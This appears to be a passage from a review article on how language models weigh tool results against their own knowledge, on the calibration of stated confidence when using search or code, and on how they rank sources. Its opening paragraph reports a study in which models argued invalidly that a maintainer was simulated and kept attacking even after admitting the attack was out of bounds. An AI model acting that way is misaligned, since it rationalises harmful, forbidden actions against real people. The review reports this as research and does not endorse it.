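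Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave about the maintainer, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If these were honest mistakes, some would probably have favoured the opposite conclusion. The researchers also replayed the episode in a simulated environment and, in the model's record of its earlier work, added notes suggesting that the maintainer was real. After about four notes on average, the model would usually acknowledge, if asked directly, that an attack was out of bounds and would do harm, but it still attacked in every run with 16 notes.

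The investigators suspect motivated reasoning, in which the model adopts whatever belief lets it continue its task. If they are right, a model's stated doubts about a tool result are not always evidence that it doubts the result. Better sources would do little to change such a model's conclusion, because it didn't base that conclusion on its sources.

### What decides a knowledge conflict

Research on knowledge conflicts began with text pasted into the prompt rather than with tools, and its early results seemed to contradict one another. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one and found that models kept their own answer about 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the wrong answer, and models accepted about 96% of them. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes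 the gap mainly to coherence. When only the name changes, the rest of the passage still fits the original answer, and models can detect the mismatch.

Jeripity Venkata then gave five models 450 questions, such as who directed a given film, each with a sentence stating a false answer. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer. "Obscure" subjects are the third with the fewest Wikipedia views, and "famous" subjects are the third with the most. Page views are a rough measure of how often the fact appeared in the model's training data.

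| Model | Sentence alone, famous | After committing, obscure | After committing, famous | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

When the false sentence arrived by itself, how well a model knew the fact made little difference to whether it adopted the sentence, except for Llama. Knowledge mattered much more when the model had answered the question in an earlier turn before seeing the false sentence. GPT-5.5 then gave up 94.6% of its answers about obscure subjects and 71.0% of those about famous ones. Llama also kept its correct answers more often than its wrong ones, at least when the prompt reminded it of what it had answered. It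 adopted the false sentence in 57% of the cases where it had been right and 83% of those where it had been wrong. The other four models showed no clear difference between right and wrong answers.

Committing to an answer seems in itself to make a model less likely to accept a contradicting one. Across all the questions, GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer 98.4% of the time when it saw only the sentence and 84.0% when it had already answered. Reminding it of its earlier answer within a single message had almost no effect (98.2%). But the two-turn version also introduced the sentence with the words "New source disagrees", so some of the drop may come from that warning. The mathematics models that ignored correct outputs had often committed themselves too, by writing out their reasoning before the program returned anything.

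Models are also more likely to reject a tool result that is far from what they believe, but the evidence for this is thinner. Some of the sentences that Llama rejected were absurd, such as one naming an Assyrian king of about 1800 BCE as the father of the US senator Rand Paul, but these were a minority of its 60 rejections. Yang and colleagues' planted search results are better evidence, since models usually accepted a plausible falsehood but seldom accepted the answer to an unrelated question. The same tendency will make models more likely to reject a true result that is surprising, such as accurate news of a president's unexpected resignation, which is far from anything in their training text.

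Instructions had the largest effect. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to rely only on the document, they adopted the false answer essentially every time. When the models were told to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, the rate fell to between 6% and 71%. The clearest case was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which almost always deferred to the document by default but hardly ever did when told not to, so its deference reflected its default behavior more than an inability to recall the answer. An experiment's prompt can therefore largely determine whether models appear to trust documents too much or too little.

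Models ought to accept corrections more readily for facts that change over time, but three studies did not find this pattern, and their results disagree with one another. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that text in the prompt easily changed earlier models' answers about facts that never change but had less effect on their answers about facts that change regularly. Jeripity Venkata found no effect from how often editors had revised a subject's Wikidata entry, but tested mostly stable facts, such as who directed a film. Yang and colleagues tested newer models with real search tools and found that the models gave up correct answers about equally often for both kinds of fact.

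In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated an older experiment with sentences like "The capital of Poland is London" on 31 open models. Larger models relied more on memory overall, partly because small models have less to remember. Some small models couldn't name any book's author even without a false sentence in the prompt, so they had no remembered answer to give instead. About half the models also resisted false sentences more when the country appears more often in text, but this effect disappeared in the two largest Qwen3 models, perhaps because they had seen enough text to know every country's capital well.

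Fouilhé and colleagues changed how often Qwen3-14B gave the remembered capital by up to 95 percentage points just by rephrasing the question, for instance as a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". Inserting unrelated prose about plant cells between the false statement and the question made some models more likely to repeat the falsehood and others less likely. It is therefore risky to compare such experiments without considering their wording, or to describe a model as trusting or distrustful on the basis of one prompt.

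### How models can be both credulous and stubborn

A tool's result can conflict with a model's knowledge because the tool's data are stale or wrong, as *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) points out, or because the model's knowledge is. An experiment that includes only one of these cases can't distinguish good judgement from a fixed habit of siding with the tool. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) included both by asking small open models 542 factual questions, first without a tool and then with a tool result that was either correct or wrong.

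| Model | Followed a correct return when its own answer was wrong | Kept its own correct answer when the return was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.8% | 6.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.3% | 9.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.0% | 10.9% |

These models usually deferred to the tool and were poor at telling when they shouldn't. They still rejected 7% to 14% of the correct returns that would have fixed a mistake. Gemma and Mistral followed correct returns less often than Qwen, but they resisted wrong ones only a few percentage points more often. All four models are small and fairly old, so these rates may not carry over to current systems.

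Ignored results seem to be much more common in mathematics and data analysis than in this kind of question. One likely reason is that the model has to do more work to get an answer from the result. The tool results in MemToC, like the planted search results that Yang and colleagues used, contained an answer that a model could copy. The agents that analysed gene activity got tables of numbers and had to draw a conclusion from them, which gave a remembered answer more opportunity to influence that conclusion. *DRNoise* supports this explanation, since GPT-5.4 switched to the false document far less often when a true report stated the right answer just as directly. If the explanation is right, models respond much more strongly to text that states an answer than to evidence that only implies one, whichever is correct. But it rests on a comparison of different models and tasks, and testing it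 would require presenting the same result in both forms.

Models that notice a problem don't reliably change their answer, whether it came from a tool or from memory. The Qwen models that repeated false code results had usually remarked on the conflict first, and the biology agents that noticed missing evidence mostly gave the remembered answer anyway. In both cases, what the model noticed should have changed its answer, or at least led it to warn the user. Varlamov and colleagues asked two people to choose the best response in 100 conflicts, and the two generally preferred a response that mentioned the disagreement to one that gave an answer without mentioning it.

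Models may reject tool results less often in ordinary use than in experiments. Augenstein and colleagues compared artificial test passages with web documents retrieved to check real claims. Knowledge conflicts were rare in the real documents, and models resisted them less than the artificial tests would suggest.

However, rejecting correct results even at a low rate can cause more errors than accepting false ones at a high rate, because correct results are so much more common. If one search in 50 returns a plausible falsehood, a model as credulous as those Yang and colleagues tested will get about 1.4% of its answers wrong by believing it. If the same model can answer 55% of its questions unaided and ignores one correct result in ten on the rest, it will get another 4.4% wrong. The actual loss depends heavily on that one-in-ten figure, which comes from small models. The six stronger models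 to which Yang and colleagues gave genuine search results answered 94% of the questions correctly, so they can have gotten at most 6% wrong by ignoring those results.

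## Does tool use make models overconfident?

The tenant sees only the answer and how confident it sounds, so they can't tell whether the model relied on a false page or ignored a good one. If the answer gives 60 days with a stated confidence of 95%, the tenant probably won't phone the housing office.

A model that uses tools should be calibrated in both its confidence in the final answer and its trust in the source behind it. About 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence should be correct, and its trust in a kind of source should match how often that kind of source is right. Most experiments measure only confidence in the final answer, usually by asking the model to write a percentage after it.

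### How researchers measure calibration

The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, counting each bin by its size:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It assigns 90% confidence to 50 of its answers and gets 40 right, and it assigns 60% to the other 50 and gets 20 right. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 10 points in the first group and 20 in the second, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of the two, 0.15.

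ECE doesn't measure whether a model's confidence helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a model that always states its own average accuracy is perfectly calibrated, even though it gives every answer the same confidence. The Brier score penalises this. It is the average of (*q* − *y*)², where *q* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. AUROC measures only ranking. It is the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

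| What the model states on the 100 questions | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on the first 50, 60% on the rest | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 60% on everything | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 80% on the first 50, 40% on the rest | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |

Lower is better for ECE and the Brier score, and higher is better for AUROC.

### Opposite effects of search and code

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether evidence tools and verification tools affect confidence differently. They ran Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, in three ways: without tools, with a tool and instructions for using it, and with a tool after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The evidence tool was a search engine, used for factual questions, and the verification tool was a code executor, used for mathematics.

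They then averaged the model's stated confidence on the questions it got wrong in all three set-ups. Each cell below gives accuracy on the whole question set, followed by that average confidence.

| Question set | No tool | Tool, instructions only | Tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (search) | 15.5%, 0.879 | 34.3%, 0.901 | 43.1%, 0.948 |
| HotpotQA (search) | 18.7%, 0.859 | 22.4%, 0.911 | 27.4%, 0.967 |
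| AIME 2024 (code) | 12.2%, 0.968 | 4.4%, 0.915 | 18.2%, 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 (code) | 15.7%, 0.968 | 5.8%, 0.904 | 19.8%, 0.879 |
| MATH-500 (code) | 63.4%, 0.971 | 48.6%, 0.913 | 77.0%, 0.890 |

The model became more confident in its mistakes with search and less confident in them with code. In the middle column, the model's weights were the same as without tools, so training can't explain the change there. But the instructions also made the model much worse at mathematics, which was a good reason for it to be less confident.

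The experiments differed in subject as well as in the kind of tool. The search experiment used factual questions, while the code experiment used mathematics, where confidence started at 0.97 and could hardly rise. Code reduced the model's severe overconfidence but did not remove it. With code, the trained model was still 87% sure of its wrong answers on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, which is about as sure as the model without search was of its wrong factual answers.

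Confidence on wrong answers alone is also a limited measure of overconfidence. The perfectly calibrated model in the last row of the earlier table states 50% confidence on average when it is wrong. If search makes a model right more often, its confidence should rise even on the questions it still gets wrong, because it can't distinguish those questions from the ones it gets right.

A rough estimate suggests that search improved overall calibration on Natural Questions but not on HotpotQA. The estimate assumes that the model without search was about as sure of its other answers as of the wrong ones in the table. On Natural Questions, this puts its average confidence at about 0.88, compared with an accuracy of 0.155, a gap of roughly 0.72. The trained search model had an ECE of 0.528. On HotpotQA, the estimated gap without search is 0.67, and the ECE with search was 0.699. The model was badly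 overconfident with or without search, and search mainly made its remaining mistakes harder to spot.

Xuan and colleagues ran this comparison on a single 3-billion-parameter model and say it is unclear how the pattern changes with size.

### Why searching might raise confidence

Xuan and colleagues' explanation is that code often signals failure and search rarely does. A faulty program may stop with a syntax error or crash halfway through, but a search engine returns pages for almost any query, whether or not they answer it. Because the pages share words with the question, a model can mistake them for support. It may also treat searching itself as due diligence.

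This is plausible, and it fits Kraishan's finding that agents react to error messages much more often than to wrong values in the usual format. But Xuan and colleagues didn't test it separately. A direct test would give the model a search tool that returns an explicit failure message when no page answers the question.

*Beyond Confidence* (Kook, So and colleagues, 2026) identifies a more mechanical cause, which affects confidence scores that developers calculate from a model's word probabilities. When a model copies a passage from a page in the conversation, it can easily predict each next word, so the copied words get high probabilities whether or not the page is right. Kook and colleagues call this copy inflation.

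In runs of the search agent Tongyi-DeepResearch, pieces of text that also appeared in the retrieved documents were about 1.6 times as probable as other text. In the median run, such pieces made up 93% of the agent's content words. When Kook and colleagues removed the documents from the conversation, the log-probabilities of the copied pieces fell about twice as far as those of the rest, which suggests that the documents had caused much of the difference. On questions the agent got wrong in every run, its average confidence score was still 87% of the highest it reached on any group of questions. Xuan and colleagues measured the confidence percentages a model writes down, so this effect of copying may not explain their result.

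Committing to an action may also make models overconfident. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes agents' overconfidence partly to a tendency to justify an action once they have chosen it. This tendency would apply to any tool, and it resembles Jeripity Venkata's finding that models give up an answer less readily after committing to it.

Confidence can also grow when models consult one another, which matters for reports from sub-agents. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agents discussed a question and reported their confidence throughout. Their confidence rose by 5.5 points in discussions that ended with the right answer and by 10.5 points in those that ended with a wrong one. The discussions that ended with a wrong answer started from lower confidence and had more room to rise, but they still finished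 near 90%. Discussion therefore narrowed, by about five points, a confidence gap that could have warned the user of a wrong answer.

### Calibration of search agents on BrowseComp and its successors

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check. Models must give a confidence level with each answer, and several later benchmarks have copied BrowseComp's format.

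*BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon et al., 2025) contains 289 similar questions for the Chinese web. DeepSeek-R1's calibration error was 59% without search and 65% with it, and the paper reports the same trend for the original BrowseComp. But search also cut R1's accuracy from 23.2% to 7.6%. If R1 was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error, or about 82% without search and 73% with it. In that case, search made R1 less confident, but its accuracy fell by more.

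Other systems in the same comparison don't follow the trend. DeepSeek-V3 had an error of 72% without search, while DeepSeek's standard search mode, which presumably used the same model, had an error of 66%. OpenAI's Deep Research had the highest accuracy, 42.9%, and an error of 9%.

*BrowseConf* (2025) reports that, on the original BrowseComp questions, answers given with 90–94% confidence were right at most 53% of the time. The confidence levels were still informative, since answers with confidence below 70% were almost never right, and those above 95% were right more than twice as often as the average answer.

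The strongest agents now get over 90% on BrowseComp, so researchers have built variants that are more difficult or easier to control. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma et al., 2025) tests agents on 830 of the original questions and has them search a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. *K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon et al., 2026) uses 300 new questions about Korea. *LoHoSearch* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) uses 544 questions generated from links between obscure Wikipedia pages.

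| Question set | Agent | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | GPT-5 | 70.1% | 9.1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | o3 | 63.5% | 16.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Claude Opus 4 | 36.1% | 12.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | GPT-4.1 | 35.4% | 54.7% |
| K-BrowseComp | GPT-5.5 | 45.7% | 31.9% |
| K-BrowseComp | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30.0% | 17.7% |
| LoHoSearch | GPT-5.5 | 34.7% | 48% |
| LoHoSearch | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.3% | 35% |
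| LoHoSearch | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.3% | 72% |

Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 searched the same documents with the same tool and were about equally accurate, but GPT-4.1's calibration error was four times as large. A model can therefore use search without being severely overconfident.

The table doesn't show that newer agents are worse calibrated, because the question sets and some of the formulas differ. Zhao and colleagues also removed questions that an agent based on DeepSeek-V3.2 answered correctly in repeated attempts. Such a filter tends to make even a well-calibrated model look overconfident if it is similar to the model used for filtering. Of the questions it answers at 80% confidence, the filter keeps a larger share of the 20% it gets wrong than of the 80% it gets right.

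The BrowseComp grading instructions, which Zhou and colleagues reprint, assign a confidence of 100% to any answer that doesn't state one. Zhao and colleagues used these instructions for part of their grading and found that some models hadn't stated their confidence. An error as large as Gemini's 72% could therefore come partly from missing confidence figures.

Better search usually improved calibration. When Chen and colleagues replaced a keyword search with a stronger one, GPT-4.1's calibration error fell from 69% to 55% and Claude Opus 4's from 22% to 13%, although o3's rose from 13% to 17%. They also suggest that calibration tends to improve when a model reasons for longer. This held for gpt-oss-20B, whose error with the stronger search fell from 36% to 28% as reasoning effort increased, but gpt-oss-120B's error stayed between 40% and 42% at every level of effort.

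An agent's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether an individual answer is right but a fairly good way to choose between answers. Zhao and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash answer each LoHoSearch question 16 times. Taking the answer with the highest stated confidence gave 24.6% accuracy, compared with 9.3% for a single attempt. A developer could therefore use an agent's confidence to decide which answers to check first, but shouldn't show users a figure such as "90%" without first recalibrating the agent's confidence on questions with known answers.

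### Does confidence follow the strength of the evidence?

A model that followed Bayes' rule would grow more confident with good evidence and less confident when its sources disagreed. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-4o reported more confidence when its sources were reputable and recent. They also gave it good evidence on science questions, with added sentences that denied half of that evidence. GPT-4o's average confidence fell only from 0.986 to 0.977, and its accuracy from 91.5% to 90.5%. The model was right to stay confident, since it could mostly tell which sentences to believe, but a user could not have told from its confidence that the source contradicted itself.

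The older GPT-3.5 did much worse on arithmetic word problems. Without help, it solved 7.8% of them and stated an average confidence of 0.74. When Kim and colleagues gave it a solution with false steps, its accuracy fell to 2.3% and its average confidence rose to 0.93.

The result also depends on how researchers measure confidence. Stronger evidence raised the models' stated confidence and the share of repeated answers that agreed, but it didn't reliably raise the probabilities they assigned to the words in their answers.

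Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested small open models on the kind of mixed passages that a search returns. They gave each model a passage with the correct answer, either alone or with two other passages. When the extra passages contradicted the correct one, the models' stated confidence stayed about the same, but expected calibration error (ECE) rose by about a third in the two models they examined closely. When the extra passages were irrelevant, confidence went up.

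Liu and colleagues suggest that extra text in itself makes models more certain, but Kim and colleagues found that irrelevant text lowered GPT-4o's confidence. Most of the difference is probably due to the set-ups, since Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4o irrelevant text instead of good evidence, whereas Liu and colleagues left the correct passage in place. Liu and colleagues' design is closer to a real search, which often returns one good page among several poor ones. With ordinary passages retrieved from Wikipedia, each of their four models had an average expected calibration error above 0.4.

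### Training with a calibration reward

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model only for correct answers, so it costs the model nothing to claim 100% confidence every time. A calibration reward makes the stated confidence count. The simplest version subtracts a Brier penalty:

reward = *y* − λ(*q* − *y*)²

As before, *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence. The weight λ sets how much calibration counts toward the reward. For any λ, the model gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right.

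With λ = 1, however, the reward gives a model little incentive to try hard questions. Correct and wrong answers both get a reward of 0 when stated with zero confidence. If a model's stated confidence equals its chance of being right, *p*, its average reward is *p*². Raising that chance from 5% to 15% adds only 0.02 to the average reward, compared with about 0.07 when λ = 1/3.

Xuan and colleagues propose a second formula that keeps the rewards for right and wrong answers apart:

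- A correct answer earns 1 + β₁[1 − (1 − *q*)²].
- A wrong answer earns −β₂*q*².

Under the margin-separated reward, a correct answer now earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0, whatever confidence the model states.

The two weights can be any positive numbers, but the model does best by being honest only if they are equal. Suppose an answer has a chance *p* of being right. The average reward is

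*p*(1 + β₁[1 − (1 − *q*)²]) − (1 − *p*)β₂*q*²

Its slope with respect to *q* is 2*p*β₁(1 − *q*) − 2(1 − *p*)β₂*q*. The reward is highest where the slope is zero, which gives

*q*/(1 − *q*) = (β₁/β₂) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

The model gets the most reward by stating the true odds multiplied by β₁/β₂. If the true chance is 60%, this means claiming 75% when β₁ is twice β₂, and 43% when β₂ is twice β₁.

If both of its weights equal β, the margin-separated reward is the Brier-based reward with λ = β/(1 + β), multiplied by 1 + β. For example, β = 1/2 corresponds to λ = 1/3. Any advantage over a Brier-based reward with a small λ therefore comes mostly from how the trainer sets the weights, or from chance.

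These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B with search on SimpleQA-verified, a set of 1,000 factual questions that the researchers didn't use in training:

| Reward | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 34.8% | 0.610 |
| Brier-based, λ = 1 | 21.2% | 0.027 |
| Brier-based, λ = 1/3 | 35.8% | 0.203 |
| Margin-separated | 36.6% | 0.192 |

The margin-separated reward cut calibration error by 68%, the largest reduction Xuan and colleagues report without a serious loss of accuracy. With λ = 1, calibration was almost perfect, but the model got far fewer questions right. Accuracy fell in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set. A model can score very well on expected calibration error (ECE) by giving wrong answers with low confidence, which is a good reason to always report accuracy alongside ECE.

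Most of the improvement came from the model stating lower confidence. The model also became somewhat better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Its AUROC rose from 0.702 to 0.763, which scaling down its confidence could not have done alone. The models searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia during training, and the gains carried over to a live web search.

The same reward also lowered the code model's ECE, from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500 and from 0.692 to 0.573 on the harder AIME 2024, where it remained high. Before this training, the code model's ECE on AIME was as bad as the search model's on HotpotQA, so the difficulty of the task may matter as much as the kind of tool.

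### Adding the tool's uncertainty to the model's

*Tools in the Loop* (Lymperopoulos and Sarathy, 2025) calculates uncertainty for the model and the tool together. It measures uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when the outcome is certain and one bit for a fair coin toss.

Suppose a diagnostic program gives a patient an 80% chance of one disease and a 20% chance of another, and picks one at random in those proportions. A language model then repeats the program's diagnosis 99% of the time. Given the diagnosis, the model's answer hardly varies, with an entropy of only 0.08 bits. The user's uncertainty should also include the program's own entropy of 0.72 bits, and leaving it out would make the system look almost certain.

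Lymperopoulos and Sarathy derive the entropy of the final answer as a sum of three terms minus two others. The three are the entropy of the answer given the tool's output, the entropy of the output given the call, and the entropy of the call given the question. From these they subtract whatever uncertainty about the output and the call would remain after seeing the answer. The subtracted terms are very hard to calculate, but often they hardly matter. If the answer depends closely on the tool's output, and the question makes it obvious how to call the tool, then approximately:

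total uncertainty = uncertainty of the answer given the output + uncertainty of the output

In the medical example this gives 0.80 bits, close to the exact figure of 0.73.

One test of the approximation used questions about iris flowers and an artificial classifier that guessed at random half the time and otherwise strongly favoured the right species. For Llama 3 8B, the combined measure had an AUROC of 0.845, compared with 0.806 for the classifier's uncertainty alone and 0.615 for the answer's alone. On questions about diabetes, the combined measure scored 0.791, the classifier's uncertainty 0.642 and the answer's 0.663. The advantage was smaller when the tool retrieved Wikipedia passages, and for one of the three models the best measure took no account of the tool.

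The method needs a tool that reports uncertainty accurately, as a good medical classifier might. A search engine doesn't report how likely a page is to be true. In the Wikipedia test, Lymperopoulos and Sarathy instead used how evenly the match scores were spread over the top five passages, which measures uncertainty about which passage is relevant. The city's out-of-date page on rent notices would match the tenant's question very well, so the method would treat the search as nearly certain.

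### Calibrated answers from badly weighted sources

Calibration is measured as an average over answers, so overconfidence about some sources can cancel out underconfidence about others. Suppose half of a model's answers about tenancy law come from official ordinances, which are right 95% of the time, and half come from letting agents' blogs, which are right 65% of the time. A model that states 80% confidence on every answer has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, even though it is underconfident when it relies on ordinances and overconfident when it relies on blogs. If four-fifths of its answers came from blogs, its accuracy would fall to 71% while its stated confidence stayed at 80%, making it overconfident overall.

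In Kim and colleagues' results, GPT-4o had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.04 with explanations that reached the right answer by guesswork or vague memory, and 0.073 with explanations based on good evidence. By this usual measure, the model was better calibrated with guesswork. But that was only because every guess in the experiment happened to be correct, and the same trust would mislead the model wherever guesses are often wrong.

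A calibration reward doesn't directly correct this, because it scores only the answer and the stated confidence. Xuan and colleagues also trained their models on pages from a single encyclopedia, which gave the models little opportunity to learn that some publishers are more reliable than others. A model trained this way may learn how often its searches succeed overall, then state the same confidence when it repeats a planted falsehood.

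Checking an answer against its source has a similar weakness. Kook and colleagues proposed scoring each run by how many of its answer's words appear in the best-matching document the agent retrieved. In their main test, this score separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.908 against 0.837. The score is a good test of whether an answer has any support in the documents, but an answer copied from a planted page would score just as well.

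To find errors like these, an evaluator has to sort answers by source as well as by stated confidence. In the tenancy example, the overall ECE is zero, but sorting by source would show that the ordinance answers are 15 points underconfident and the blog answers are 15 points overconfident.

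## Can models tell a reliable source from an unreliable one?

If a model states 80% confidence both when it relies on an ordinance and when it relies on a letting agent's blog, it may be failing to distinguish the two sources, or it may distinguish them without using the difference in its answer. To find out which, researchers keep a claim fixed, change one feature of its source, such as the publisher's name or track record, and see whether the model's answer changes. Psychologists call such a feature a cue, and it is useful only if it is more common on correct reports than on incorrect ones.

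### Governments first, individuals last

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open-weight models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. They used invented facts so that the models couldn't rely on what they had learned in training. They made 7,440 pairs of tables about 373 fictional people, buildings, companies and other things, with each pair disagreeing on one detail, such as a date of birth. They attributed the tables to invented sources: a government office, a newspaper, a named person, or a social media user such as @GrantedMortal7505. The model had to pick one of the two values. They measured how far the source labels shifted the probability of each answer, compared with the same tables without labels.

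All 13 models favored a table with a source over one marked "No source available". Eleven preferred both governments and newspapers to both named people and social media users, and the overall ranking put governments first and newspapers second. All the models also favored newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

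The models used these preferences to settle conflicts, often when they had no basis for choosing either side. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10%, even when neither table had a source.

A model's stated view of which source is more credible only roughly predicts which one it will follow. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the models stated the same preference they had shown in their answers, but more strongly. In 38, they stated the opposite preference.

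### Names, topics and credentials

Real publishers have reputations, which models pick up in training. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, asked 12 models, most of them small, to choose between paired news stories or research abstracts. One task was to choose the story with the higher journalistic standards. The two texts in each pair had the same meaning but different publishers' names, so any consistent preference had to come from the name.

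The larger models strongly preferred some publishers to others and ranked them similarly. A second model is therefore unlikely to catch a mistake that the first makes by trusting the wrong publisher.

Some of the preferences were sensible. The models had learned, at least roughly, that a source's reliability depends on the kind of question. They chose papers attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for medical topics and 19% of the time for computer vision. They chose the retailer Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% of the time for groceries.

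Other preferences depended on how the prompt described the source. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when the prompt gave its full name, but only 53% of the time when it gave its real X handle, @apfactcheck. Khan and colleagues warn that an impostor could exploit this sensitivity by choosing its name carefully, though they didn't test this. Some models also valued an outlet's age differently depending on whether the prompt gave its founding year or its number of years in business. They were more consistent about a journal's h5-index, a measure of how often researchers cite its recent papers.

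A publisher's name can also outweigh the text. Khan and colleagues took 3,855 news events from AllSides, a site that pairs coverage from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, and asked models to choose one of three articles on each. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed the choices of most of the larger models. Models chose right-leaning articles more often when they appeared under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favor any outlet did little to stop this.

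The results show that models rank sources and that names affect their choices, but neither experiment shows whether the preferred sources are right more often. Schuster and colleagues used fictional facts, and Khan and colleagues had models choose what to show a reader rather than what to believe. Whether the ranking matches reliability will vary by subject.

### Repetition can reverse the ranking

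Schuster and colleagues next set one government table against a social media claim presented in three ways. The results table gives the average change in the models' preference compared with a single social media table.

| How the social media claim appeared | Change in preference (points) |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, from two different users | 33.9 |
| One table, attributed to both users | 6.2 |
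| Two identical tables, both from the same user | 30.0 |

With two tables, every model switched to the social media claim, whether the tables came from two users or one.

Siding with two users against a government office can be reasonable. If each user is right 75% of the time on a two-answer question and their errors are independent, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 9 to 1, which exactly offsets the word of an office that is right 90% of the time. But the same two users had little effect when they appeared in the same table, and one user who appeared twice had almost as much effect as two. The models were mostly responding to how many times the text appeared, which isn't evidence of whether it is true.

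Rewording the text doesn't remove the effect. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that redundant paraphrases also influence models' answers to yes-or-no questions. Explicit conflicting evidence weakened the effect but didn't eliminate it, and larger models tended to be more stable.

Schuster and colleagues found that telling models to ignore simple repetition helped but usually didn't restore the original ranking of sources. They then retrained Gemma-3-4B, one of their smallest models, on pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one table appeared twice. The training penalised the model when its answer with the repeated table differed from the original model's answer without the repetition. Combined with a prompt to consider credibility, this cut the effect of repetition from 45.9 points to 9.6 in conflicts between a government table and one without a source.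 The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government table. In conflicts between government and social media sources, the effect fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

The training used only newspapers and named people, so the improvement carried over to new kinds of source. But this result comes from one small model that chose between two tables without reasoning. The retrained model also treated two users in separate tables more like two users in the same table. That is an improvement if the users copied each other or if only the layout differs, but a model that learns to discount all repetition could also discount real confirmation.

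### Copies and confirmations

Many of the articles a news search returns repeat other articles. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) linked 18.9% of 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because their sample held only about 28% of the full collection and would often have included one copy but not the other. They labelled 150 of the linked pairs and found that the most common reasons for the match were a shared news agency story (52 pairs) and shared ownership (40). Another 27 pairs were false matches, mostly due to standard text such as login notices.

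They then tested whether models count such copies as separate confirmations. They gave four models false claims about invented people, backed by reports from invented outlets. In one version, they added a note explaining that all the reports were reprints of a single wire story. The table shows how often each model accepted the claim.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies with the note | Three different wordings |
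|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The models accepted true and false claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, because the reports were their only information. The rates therefore measure how strongly reports influenced a model, not how well it spotted lies. For Llama and phi4, three copies of a report had far more influence than one, and the note made no significant difference.

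Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected when given the note, though it seems to have handled it best. Three copies of one story provide no more evidence than one report, and Pro accepted a single report 64% of the time. If it had counted the copies as one report, its acceptance rate would have returned to about 64%, but it fell to 0%. Pro may have treated the note as a sign that the story was false.

A model needs to know where reports came from to judge how much weight to give their agreement. Suppose two reports give the same answer to a question with two possible answers, each report is right 80% of the time, and the model starts with no opinion. If the reports are independent, their answer is 94% likely to be right. If one is a copy of the other, the answer is only 80% likely to be right. The text could be the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only the text can give the right probability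 every time. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves a general version of this result.

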